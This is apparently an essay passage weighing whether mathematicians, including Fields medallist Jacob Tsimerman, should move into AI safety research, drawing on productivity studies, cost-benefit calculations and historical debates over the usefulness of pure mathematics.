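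Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra expense. His cost figures are averages for biomedical researchers, many of whom have laboratories to refit, whereas a mathematician mostly needs time. The figures also measure the money needed to attract people who would not otherwise have moved. Bostrom is addressing people who might move because his argument convinces them, and they should need less.

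### Fields medallists after the prize

Few scientists are as free to choose their problems as a new Fields medallist. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders, mathematicians who had won other major prizes and had heavily cited early work but never received the medal. Luck plays a large part in who wins, which makes the comparison fairer. The committee awards at most four medals every four years, and only to people under 40. Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won in 2002 had he been born about three weeks later, according to his *New York Times* obituary.

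Until the year of the award, the medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year. Afterwards, Borjas and Doran estimate, the medallists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the contenders' record, or 24% fewer by another of their estimates. The medallists' papers also received fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students.

Part of the reason is that the medallists began to work in new fields. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran defined each mathematician's comfort zone as the two fields in which he had published most before the medal, plus as many as 15 fields closely related to each. Before the medal year, about 5% of the papers in both groups fell outside this zone. Afterwards the share rose to 10% among the contenders and 25% among the medallists.

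A paper outside a mathematician's comfort zone took about 0.2 years longer to produce. For someone who publishes four papers a year, that lengthens the wait for the paper from three months to almost five and a half. Borjas and Doran used this delay to estimate how much of the medallists' decline in output came from exploring. The medal raised the share of papers outside the comfort zone by about 15 percentage points, or 0.6 papers out of four a year. At 0.2 extra years each, these take up 0.12 years, or 12% of the medallist's time. That is half of the 24% fall in output. The other half may come partly from more leisure and more invitations to give speeches.

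Some of these moves into other fields went very well. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work on the topology of many-dimensional spaces. He later worked on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which astonished a young physicist because physicists study them early in their training. Smale went on to build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory and to contribute to biology, astronomy and economics. René Thom developed catastrophe theory after his medal, and David Mumford worked on the mathematics of vision. Borjas and Doran chose these three because they are famous, so their cases don't show how often such moves succeed, but they do show that a great pure mathematician can do important work far outside their original field.

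The medallists were mostly following their interests, however, and the pendulum was not an urgent problem. Codebreaking is a better example of mathematicians taking up an urgent problem. In 1932 Marian Rejewski, a young mathematician at Poland's Cipher Bureau, used the theory of permutations to work out the wiring of the German Enigma machine. During the Second World War, the logician Alan Turing and the topologist Max Newman joined Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. Within a few years of changing subject, both had done work that mattered a great deal to the war.

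For these codebreakers, a correct solution turned gibberish into readable German, so a newcomer who went wrong could find out within days. People in AI safety often lack this advantage. Someone who thinks she has shown that a future AI system will be safe may have no comparable test until the system exists.

### How much better the new problem must be

None of these studies measures the value of an urgent answer. A citation shows that another researcher mentioned a paper, perhaps years after anyone needed the result. A grant application shows what a scientist is willing to try. In a count of papers, a proof counts the same whether it arrives before or after a deadline. Suppose a researcher moves into AI safety and publishes one paper, showing that a popular method of checking AI systems doesn't work. Her record will show a steep fall in productivity, but if companies drop the method in time,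 she may have done more good than in her whole previous career.

The studies can still suggest how large a loss to allow for. Let q be a researcher's productivity on the new problem as a share of her productivity on the old one, and let R be how many times more valuable a unit of progress is on the new problem. Moving is worthwhile if

q × R > 1.

After the largest pivots, a researcher's chance of writing a highly cited paper falls to roughly a third of what it was. If her productivity falls by the same proportion, the new problem must be more than three times as valuable as the old one for the move to be worthwhile.

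She may also need time to retrain. If work on either problem will be useful for another T years, and she spends the first t of them learning, the condition becomes

q × (T − t) × R > T.

With two years of retraining and a third of her former productivity after that, the new problem has to be this much more valuable:

| Years in which her work is useful | Break-even value of R |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 |
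| 10 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | no value is enough |

A factor of three or four is small by the standards of the earlier comparisons. In the example of a theorem that AI would otherwise prove in year 6, the prospect of AI cut the value of four years' work from $80 million to $10 million. If safety work had originally been worth as much as the theorem, and kept its value, it would now be worth eight times as much as the theorem. That more than makes up for a two-thirds loss of productivity, unless only about three years are left.

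The calculation assumes that a third of the productivity yields a third of the value, which is often false when there is a deadline. Suppose a proof is needed in six years and would take a researcher four years at full productivity. At a third of that productivity it would take her twelve, and an unfinished proof may be worth nothing. She should therefore prefer problems where partial results help or where others can continue her work.

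An average of a third can also hide big differences between people. Suppose that one in three mathematicians would be as good at safety research as at mathematics, that the other two would achieve nothing, and that nobody can tell in advance who is who. A mathematician with ten useful years left spends the first year learning. If the move is permanent, she can expect three years' worth of full productivity on the new problem, compared with ten on the old one, so R must exceed 3.3. But suppose she can tell after the first year whether she is any good, and go back if she isn't. She then has a one-in-three chance of nine good years on the new problem and a two-in-three chance of nine years in mathematics. Moving is worthwhile if

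(1/3 × 9 × R) + (2/3 × 9) > 10,

which is true for any R above 1.3.

So the option to return matters more than most of the differences between the studies. A tenured professor who takes leave usually has that option, but a doctoral student who abandons her thesis may not, even though she has fewer habits to unlearn. A funder acting on Bostrom's argument could probably get more good researchers to change problems by paying for trial years, with a guaranteed job to go back to, than by raising salaries.

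### A medallist who moved

The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. At a press conference the same day, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

Tsimerman was 38 and known mainly for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, which connects number theory with geometry. He had spent much of his career doing a mild version of what Bostrom recommends. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes him looking for areas where he could use tools that the specialists there did not have. In 2018, he and two colleagues used methods from his work on André–Oort to prove a conjecture in Hodge theory, another branch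 of geometry. Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate, said of him, "He can learn anything." This record makes Tsimerman more likely to succeed in a new field than the average researcher in the study of pivots, although Hodge theory is much closer to number theory than AI safety is.

The medal had already changed what Tsimerman worked on. Two years earlier he had realised he was close to winning it, and he let himself become obsessed. He gave up the small projects he did for fun and chose work he thought would impress the judges, including a paper that required months of dense calculation he had been avoiding. Bostrom suspected that mathematicians choose some problems mainly because they are famously hard. Tsimerman's account suggests that prizes do influence the choice, and that a leading researcher will change problems when the reward is large enough.

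Tsimerman agrees with much of Bostrom's argument. On more capable successors, he told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics "within two years". Some mathematicians think AI will keep struggling to build theories, as opposed to solving stated problems. Tsimerman replied that people had made similar predictions about contest problems and then about research, and had been wrong each time. He stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist. At the press conference he advised young people to keep learning and to engage with AI.

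He also thinks that safety work is urgent and that mathematicians can do it. "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high," he said, so people need a very high level of assurance. He thinks mathematicians could study how systems of many AI agents behave and prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways. Such a proof requires a precise definition of "unintended", and skill in number theory may not help much in writing one.

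They seem further apart on Bostrom's definition of a discovery. Tsimerman loves to be the first to solve a problem. Up close, he said, "you just want to win". Someone who solves a problem a day before anyone else gets all the glory, but on Bostrom's account she has given the world the result one day sooner. Tsimerman could accept that this is what a theorem is worth to other people and still have enjoyed competing for twenty years.

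Tsimerman may also have had reasons to leave mathematics that were unrelated to Bostrom's argument. He has written that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and might not want to continue if AI did that for them. As a teenager, he retired from competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, since he could only do worse. Some mathematicians have suggested that he was again quitting at his peak, or have pointed out that AI companies pay far more than universities do. He could have had these motives and still been concerned about safety, and Quanta had reported his shift toward safety research before he announced the job. But his move is weak evidence that Bostrom's argument could persuade a mathematician who still expected to enjoy decades of mathematics.

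The accounts in Understanding AI and Coda Story do not make clear whether he resigned his professorship at the University of Toronto or took leave. If he took leave, the move would resemble the trial year in the calculation above, and a much smaller advantage for safety work would justify it. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Coda Story's request for comment in August. He moved too recently for anyone to know how good he will be at the new work.

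He may achieve more by recruiting than by proving theorems. The day after the announcement, he said he was using his new publicity to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can". He had also begun organising events to prepare mathematicians for AI, in place of ordinary conferences. If three people of similar ability enter the field because of him, he will have quadrupled his contribution. He will have added much less, and possibly done harm, if his recruits would have come anyway or if they join AI companies to make models more powerful.

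### Disagreement and anger

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, disagrees with Tsimerman's forecast. He expects mathematicians to keep inventing theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. He said that the joy of mathematics will remain, and that people will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves. That shifting definition makes his prediction hard to refute. Many of the mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed held views similar to Deng's.

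Deng was talking about the future of mathematics and did not criticise Tsimerman's decision. If he is right, a mathematician who leaves gives up more, because no successor will soon do the creative part of her work. This makes R smaller in the break-even calculation, but R could still be above three if the danger from AI is as great as Tsimerman believes.

Other people did criticise the decision. A mathematics professor, speaking off the record to Coda Story, called it "a dick move". The article doesn't give the professor's reasons, but it quotes other mathematicians on why they distrust the companies. Joshua Grochow, of the University of Colorado Boulder, said that AI companies use mathematics for publicity, because if their systems have solved the hardest intellectual subject, customers will conclude that they can solve anything. Ila Varma, of the University of Toronto, objected to companies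 using her discipline to tell people that AI is intelligent and should do their thinking for them. Hiring a new Fields medallist makes that message more convincing, whatever he works on.

Max Weinreich, of the City University of New York, argues that mathematicians should use their intellectual authority to oppose AI's development. His worries extend beyond mathematics to include the environmental and financial risks of the AI boom. He thinks Tsimerman's medal gave Tsimerman a rare chance to speak against the industry with some authority, and that Tsimerman used it to join the industry instead.

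There is a reasonable case for working inside a company. Studying how systems of AI agents behave requires access to the most capable ones, which companies keep to themselves for some time before release. If Bostrom is right that safety research will go fastest once the real system exists, employees of the company that builds it will be best placed to do that research. But employees give up some control over what they study and publish, and they cannot be sure that the company will act on a result that would delay a product. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the terms of the job, which outsiders do not know.

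Some people who are very worried about AI share the critics' distrust. A mathematician opens *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on LessWrong, by reporting that many colleagues are thinking of joining the leading AI companies, and that some of the best have done so without considering existential risk "for five minutes". He thinks it would be much easier to persuade them not to go than to turn them into safety researchers. His conversations with people he knows well have persuaded about 20 of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, but he doubts that this would work with strangers. He sees Tsimerman as the only other academic mathematician writing about the danger, though in a gentler tone than he would like.

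### Mathematicians in AI safety so far

Before Tsimerman, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, also invited mathematicians into the subject. Between about 2012 and 2014, it was telling people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. It tried to divide the problem into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. According to a participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, MIRI later mostly gave up on completing its technical programme in time. When someone in the same discussion asks whether this strategy ever drew in a person who went on to do useful work, nobody offers an example.

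Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, is the most pessimistic. He believes that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution, and that it "doesn't seem to work to point people at the problem". He says newcomers seldom stay focused on a large, unresolved question for years while making cumulative progress on it. He admits that he may be deluded. He would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence. Another participant would also have them look for ways to stop anyone from building superintelligence soon.

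Part of this argument is about elasticity. If the total effort falls so far short that tripling it wouldn't help, one more mathematician adds almost nothing, however well her talent transfers. But researchers can be far from a full solution and still make steady gains in safety. A method that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% would be worth more than almost any theorem, even though it wouldn't solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen's figure also depends on how hard he thinks the problem is, and Cotton-Barratt assumed in his model that nobody knows the difficulty even roughly.

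His complaint about newcomers concerns talent more directly, but it doesn't count against all mathematicians. He cites Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, Fields medallists who rebuilt the foundations of their subjects, as models of the patience he has in mind. If he is right about what the work requires, a medallist who builds theories may be better suited to it than one who solves problems before others do. Sarnak considers Tsimerman both a problem solver and a theory builder. But as a student, Tsimerman spent eight months reading theory before begging Sarnak for a concrete problem, and alignment has few concrete problems.

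*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at MIRI, provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and proves that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited amounts against those probabilities while risking only a fixed amount. Philosophers and logicians had long wanted such a method. The paper shows that mathematicians can turn a vague alignment question into a theorem, but AI companies do not use the method to control their systems.

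Paul Christiano had more practical success. He studied mathematics at MIT and competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2017 he and five colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which clip was better. A second program learned from the answers to predict what people wanted, and the AI system trained on those predictions. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. AI companies later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions, though some critics think this did more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

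Christiano turned to AI safety early in his career and had trained in theoretical computer science, so his example doesn't settle whether established researchers can change problems. He also worked with people who knew machine learning well. His success fits the evidence that doctoral applicants did better in admissions when someone in the new discipline vouched for them, and it suggests that a mathematician should look for collaborators before a topic. Nobody has counted the mathematicians who tried safety research and achieved nothing, so we can't estimate the odds from a few successes or a general sense of failure.

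A working mathematician in the discussion agreed with a complaint that many of the open problems are too vague or too hard. Some concern objects that cannot exist, such as a world in which a false mathematical statement is true. Before proving anything about such an object, a researcher has to do some philosophy to decide what properties it should have. Others require proofs about arbitrary computer programs, which are so varied that little is true of all of them.

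Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, is trying to make the subject easier to enter. While he was writing a survey of AI safety for mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems. In 2026 he released them as a public collection organised into eight research agendas. A newcomer can now begin with a stated problem, as Tsimerman did with Sarnak. But someone could make a question precise by removing whatever connected it to real AI systems, and very able people could then spend years answering it.

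## Whether the uses of pure theory can be foreseen

Levine's collection of open problems is a guess about which mathematics AI safety will need. Many mathematicians distrust such guesses because people have so often found uses for theory that its inventors never imagined. If nobody can predict which theorems people will need, mathematicians can't follow advice to work on the urgent ones.

### Two theorems and their later uses

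A commenter on *Superintelligence odds and ends V* raised this objection. He conceded that it is hard to see why the world needed a proof of the Poincaré conjecture when it came rather than later. But he wrote that a result's usefulness lies in the other results it combines with, and he gave two examples.

Oskar Perron proved the first theorem in 1907, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912. It concerns square tables of numbers, called matrices. If every number in the table is positive, there is exactly one list of positive numbers, apart from scaling, that the matrix stretches without changing the proportions. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page used such a list in PageRank, the ranking method on which they built Google. They wanted a web page to count as important if important pages linked to it, which sounds circular. So they imagined someone who follows a random link 85% of the time and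 otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. The score of page i is the share of time this person spends there:

r(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the sum of r(j)/L(j) over all pages j that link to i),

where N is the number of pages and L(j) is the number of links on page j. Because of the random jumps, every number in the corresponding matrix is positive, so the theorem guarantees that exactly one set of scores fits. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the formula over and over.

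The second theorem is Fermat's little theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is a prime number that doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used this fact in a form of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key first. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. Someone who wants to send the number 4 works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets 4 as the remainder. Fermat's theorem implies that the two powers cancel, because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of both 3 − 1 and 11 − 1. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret 7, but nobody knows how to factor the product of two primes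 hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

The commenter thought that Google would have been no worse off if the Perron–Frobenius theorem had been proved fifty years later, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. He asked who could analyse such a process and decide what to work on at once and what to leave for later.

Häggström agreed that the process is horribly complex, but replied that people have to set research priorities under uncertainty, as they do with everything else. He asked the commenter to imagine having no idea which mattered more, proving the Riemann hypothesis or finding out whether the number of primes between 3,468,201 and a certain 24-digit number is odd or even. A mathematician with no view on such questions couldn't choose anything to work on.

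This shows that mathematicians can rank problems, but they would rank those two by depth, whereas Bostrom asks them to rank by date. The commenter saw this gap and answered that the argument about time helps only someone who can find out when people will need a result. He thought the timing was clear for a treatment for Ebola or a new antibiotic, but unclear for most research.

Bostrom can accept that answer, because he needs only a few problems to have a recognisable deadline. A mathematician who stops working on a problem that has none may still be giving up something urgent without knowing it, so it matters how often theory turns out to be useful soon.

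It also matters what people do when they need a theorem that doesn't exist. Even the delay of two hundred years might have hindered Google very little. Each time a computer applies the PageRank formula, the gap between any two guesses at the scores shrinks by at least 15%, and a good student could use this to show that the scores settle on a single answer. Fermat's theorem was harder to do without, because Rivest and his colleagues could hardly have wanted a proof that the two powers cancel if they had known nothing about how remainders behave. The commenter himself pointed out that the final step in both cases was to ask an interesting new question, and people ask such questions partly because of the theorems they already know.

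### The case for leaving researchers alone

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner (1939), the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that "Marconi was inevitable" and gave the credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither Maxwell nor Hertz considered practical uses.

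Flexner applies Bostrom's reasoning to only one of the three men. He discounts Marconi because somebody else would have built a radio, but doesn't ask how long the world would have waited for another Maxwell or Hertz. The wait for another Hertz might have been short, since the British physicist Oliver Lodge was producing similar waves along wires in 1888.

Flexner's mathematical examples are more striking. Gauss kept his work on non-Euclidean geometry to himself for decades, and Flexner thinks relativity would have been impossible without it. Group theory was an abstract curiosity before physicists used it to explain the light that atoms give off. The mathematicians who founded the theory of probability wanted to understand gambling, and insurers now depend on their work. Flexner chose these cases because they succeeded, but he denies that everything scientists do will find a use. He accepts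 that some money will go to waste, and he doesn't think research needs a use to justify it.

Some of Flexner's heroes did roughly what Bostrom recommends. As a student, Paul Ehrlich stained tissue samples because he enjoyed it, and doctors later used his methods to examine blood. But Ehrlich then deliberately took up syphilis and worked on it until he had a drug. Flexner similarly describes Frederick Banting's work on insulin as coming when others had built up theory with no purpose in mind and it was ready to be applied to practical problems. A reader could accept all of Flexner's history and still conclude that, once a problem is urgent, some of the people who know the theory should work on it.

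In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, goes further and says that any attempt to steer science towards outside goals must fail: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest in sight of each other because each new piece shows the others what they can try next. If one person directed them all, the group would achieve little more than that person could alone. Polanyi recalls that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme for technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He adds that Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, because physicists still had to make a dozen or more major discoveries first.

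The story shows that two clever people could miss a use that was months away, but thousands of others were already building the bomb in secret. Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about such a bomb in August 1939, less than a year after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The use was unforeseeable in 1905 but fairly plain to specialists by 1939. Someone trying to predict which theory will matter in the next ten years is in a position more like that of the specialists in 1939.

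Polanyi also describes experts who tried and failed to identify neglected subjects. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, asked its committees to list fields that deserved more support. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. The Society recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry there. However, the committees were looking for gaps in science as a whole, with no particular purpose or date to guide them. It is easier to decide what engineers must know before they switch on a particular machine.

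Polanyi mainly objects to central authority over research, which Bostrom doesn't propose. In Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, a helper who chooses to move to another corner of the puzzle is still acting on her own initiative. Polanyi also allows that in an emergency all scientists may willingly apply their gifts to tasks of public interest. If Bostrom is right about the intelligence explosion, it would seem to qualify as one. The remaining disagreement is over whether such an emergency has begun.

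### The distance from theorem to invention

Flexner and Polanyi argue from examples, which can be found for almost any claim. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers through their citations. A paper cited by a patent is one step from invention, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of the business school where the two worked, reports that 80% of the papers cited at least once eventually led to a patent. Most of the linked papers were two to four steps away. Patents cited mathematics directly less often than any other field, but mathematics had many indirect links.

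The 80% may overstate how much inventors relied on earlier papers. Authors cite papers for background as well as for results they need, and a chain of four citations may include nothing that the inventor used. Citations also miss some real influences, since someone who patents an encryption device doesn't have to cite a letter that Fermat wrote in 1640. The figures make it hard to argue that pure mathematics is cut off from practical life, but they don't show which inventions would have come later without it.

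The time lags are sometimes short. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited in patent applications* (2023) describes a study of 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had cited work from 40% of them, on average 3.7 years after publication, and in some cases after ten or twelve. But the average leaves out the 60% with no citation so far, and a project from 2016 had only a few years to collect one. A lag as long as Fermat's could not appear in such data. Life scientists had the most citations, and their record is a poor guide to how soon patent applications will cite work in topology.

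In work for the European Patent Office, Guellec found that discoveries influence inventions in their own domain sooner than inventions in other domains, and that a domain's foundational discoveries remain influential for a long time. This counts against the objection, because specialists have some chance of foreseeing uses within their own domain. The uses that surprise everyone tend to be in distant domains and take longer to arrive.

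### What a short postponement costs

Suppose capable machines will arrive in ten years and could then prove any theorem that people turn out to need. Leaving a theorem to them does practical harm only if somebody would have used it before then. Suppose also that first uses turn up at random, at a constant average rate. The chance of a use within ten years depends heavily on the average wait:

| Average wait for a first use | Chance of a use within ten years |
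|---|---|
| 4 years | 92% |
| 20 years | 39% |
| 50 years | 18% |
| 300 years | 3% |

The long delays in the stories of Fermat and Perron therefore support Bostrom's argument. If a theorem goes unused for three centuries, people lose almost nothing by getting it ten years later. Only uses that are unforeseeable and come soon after the proof would weaken his argument.

Dijkgraaf, a physicist who later directed Flexner's institute, writes that the usefulness of its research came "much faster than expected", and credits the institute with helping to start the nuclear and digital revolutions. Flexner's essay mentions a theory of gases that Einstein published in 1924 and 1925. The theory seemed to have no practical meaning, but about fifteen years later it helped to explain the strange behaviour of liquid helium.

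The table also leaves out the intermediate steps. If each discovery depends on the one before, delaying the first by ten years could delay the last by ten years too, even if the practical use is a century away. Machines that completed the later steps much faster would make up most of the lost time, but without them people would lose the full ten years. The reply to Flexner therefore rests on the same forecast about successors as the rest of Bostrom's argument, and someone who rejects that forecast has no reason to find long lags reassuring.

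### Pure mathematics in AI safety

The objection is harder to answer if the urgent work depends on mathematics that nobody considered urgent, and safety researchers have used a good deal of pure mathematics.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb answered a question about statements that assert their own provability. He showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can already prove the statement. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, that this theorem rules out an obvious design for an AI that builds a successor. In that design, the AI builds the successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. If the successor acts on proofs from the same system, the AI has to prove that whatever the system proves is true, and Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any consistent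 system.

In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved a lemma they needed for a result about extending functions. It implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Nelson Elhage and colleagues used this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to explain how a neural network can represent many more features than it has neurons, which is one reason it is so hard to tell what a network is doing from its individual neurons.

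The most pointed example comes from a Fields medallist. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that geometers can always smooth out the singularities, such as crossings and sharp points, in shapes defined by polynomial equations. He received the medal in 1970, partly for this theorem. Around 2000 the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe applied it to machine learning. A network's settings can often vary in some directions with hardly any effect on its errors, and the best settings then form a shape with singularities. Watanabe measured how quickly the good settings run out as one demands better performance. The settings whose error is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly like

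ε^λ.

With one setting w and an error of w², λ is 1/2. With an error of w⁴, λ is 1/4, because the curve is flatter near its minimum and many more values of w do nearly as well. The error of a large network has a much more complicated shape, but Hironaka's theorem guarantees that λ is still well defined. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer in Melbourne, and others now estimate λ during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes. It is still unclear whether this will make any AI system safer.

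Nobody could have foreseen these uses when the theorems were new. Löb and Hironaka worked before the field of AI safety existed. The gaps between theorem and use were about 58, 38 and 60 years. Foresight wasn't needed, because all three theorems would still have been ready in time if they had come a decade later. These gaps are a weak guide to the future, since a young field is bound to draw mostly on mathematics older than itself. A theorem from 2027 might be used in safety research by 2030.

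The safety researchers needed somebody who knew the old theorem and recognised where it applied. An algebraic geometer can do this for Hironaka's work, but a machine learning specialist usually can't. This is a reason for mathematicians from many branches to take an interest in safety, and it suggests that Bostrom's recommendation could do some good even if no one can say which branch will matter.

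Rough guesses about which branch will matter may also be good enough. Suppose safety will need one new theorem from one of fifty branches of mathematics, and experts list ten branches with a 60% chance of including the right one. Each branch on the list then has a 6% chance of being right, and each of the other forty has a 1% chance. A mathematician who moves to a branch on the list becomes six times as likely to be working in the right one, though she will still probably be in the wrong one. Even if the move cut her productivity by two thirds, it would double her chance of finding the theorem. But it would be foolish for everyone to move, because there is a 40% chance that the right branch isn't on the list.

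Some funders are already making bets like this. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began paying specialists in category theory to help develop ways of describing the world precisely enough to prove that an AI system will act safely in it. Category theory started in the 1940s as an aid to topology. The agency chose it for this new use before knowing whether it would work, and may have picked the wrong theory.

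### Questions that come before their concepts

Another reader of Bostrom's passage, in an online discussion in 2014, thought that Bostrom had misunderstood what mathematics is for. On this view, progress in mathematics expands what people can think. One example is the question of how to tell, from a description of any physical system, how much suffering it contains. The answer would probably consist of formulas about objects that mathematicians haven't invented yet. Working on such a question before there is a language for the answer would then waste effort, and the pure mathematicians who create new languages would be doing more useful work.

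Some historical cases support this. Polanyi remarks that Copernicus and Kepler told Newton where to find discoveries "unthinkable to themselves". When Einstein needed a way to describe curved space in 1912, his friend Marcel Grossmann found that Bernhard Riemann and later geometers had already developed one. Without their work, Einstein would have had to invent the geometry before he could finish general relativity.

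But people often create new concepts by working on a question that they can't yet state properly. Alan Turing gave a precise definition of computation in 1936 because he wanted to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical question. Flexner's gamblers had no theory of probability until mathematicians tried to help them. Newton developed calculus partly to deal with motion, but he also spent decades on alchemy, where he lacked the idea of a chemical element and made no progress.

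Newton presumably couldn't tell at the time which of these efforts was premature. One useful sign is whether a smaller version of the question has an answer. He could calculate the path of a single planet and compare it with observations, while his experiments with metals never gave him a result he could build on. Someone who wants to define what it means for an AI system to act as intended could start with a very simple system and check whether the definition still works for a slightly more complicated one. If it keeps failing, she may be too early, which is the danger Ord calls nearsightedness.

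The missing concept could also come from an unrelated part of mathematics, as Einstein's geometry did. Riemann presented his ideas in 1854, almost sixty years before Einstein needed them. A mathematician who thinks machines will overtake people in ten years can't count on a similar accident in time. If she believes that safety lacks a concept, she therefore has more reason to try to develop it herself.

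## Whether human understanding is the point of research

Many mathematicians would object to Bostrom's account of discovery even if people could foresee which theorems they will need, because they think research is valuable for the understanding people gain by doing it. On this view, if people stop working on a theorem and a machine proves it ten years later, they still miss the understanding they would have gained from the work.

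### Who does the thinking

Häggström raised this objection himself in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, as the best one he could find. The main value of a mathematical discovery may lie in the process that leads to it, and an ordinary human may have to do the thinking. By his account, this human could have many years of education and some caffeine, but not much other enhancement.

He then rejected the idea as arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic", and added that it would never persuade taxpayers. People may well prefer songs and novels by humans. Häggström, an amateur chess player, is much less thrilled by games between computers than by games between grandmasters, although the computers play better. But hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the argument comes close to the claim that the public should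 fund research because mathematicians like doing it.

Some mathematicians cheerfully admit that they do research because they enjoy it. Harris recalls in *Knowledge Collapse* that Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians chose their profession "because we like it". Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, is less comfortable with this motive. He writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he worries about asking the world to wait far longer for answers because a tiny fraction of its people enjoy the search.

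The point about taxpayers matters less here than it would in a debate about funding. Bostrom is addressing researchers deciding what to do with their careers, and someone can have a good reason to stay in her field even if that reason would be a poor argument for a grant.

One commenter on Häggström's post argued that the objection wasn't arbitrary. The commenter wrote that mathematicians struggle to understand mathematical structures, and that theorems are "just a spin-off" that helps people organise careers and remember key facts. On this view, humanity's task is not to add to a list of proven truths. Häggström agreed that progress in mathematics is more than theorems, but he asked whether unenhanced humans had to do all the rest as well, and nobody answered.

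A defender could answer that it depends on what people want. Someone who wants to play the piano isn't being chauvinistic when she insists on using her own fingers. Similarly, if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, people have to do the understanding, but they don't necessarily have to make the discoveries.

### How Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston, a 1982 Fields medallist, gave the best-known version of the objection in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians are "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". He pointed to the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof,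 and that mathematicians were unhappy because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

Understanding is also harder to write down than a theorem. Thurston listed seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, the speed at an instant and what a curve looks like under an ever more powerful microscope. These differences tend to disappear in a formal definition. He found that knowledge in his own field was held mainly in the minds of the people working on a topic, and only secondarily in documents. At a workshop in 1980, some parts of a proof took him two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true.

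Thurston's first subject was foliations, which fill a space with layers that fit together like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and Thurston soon moved on too.

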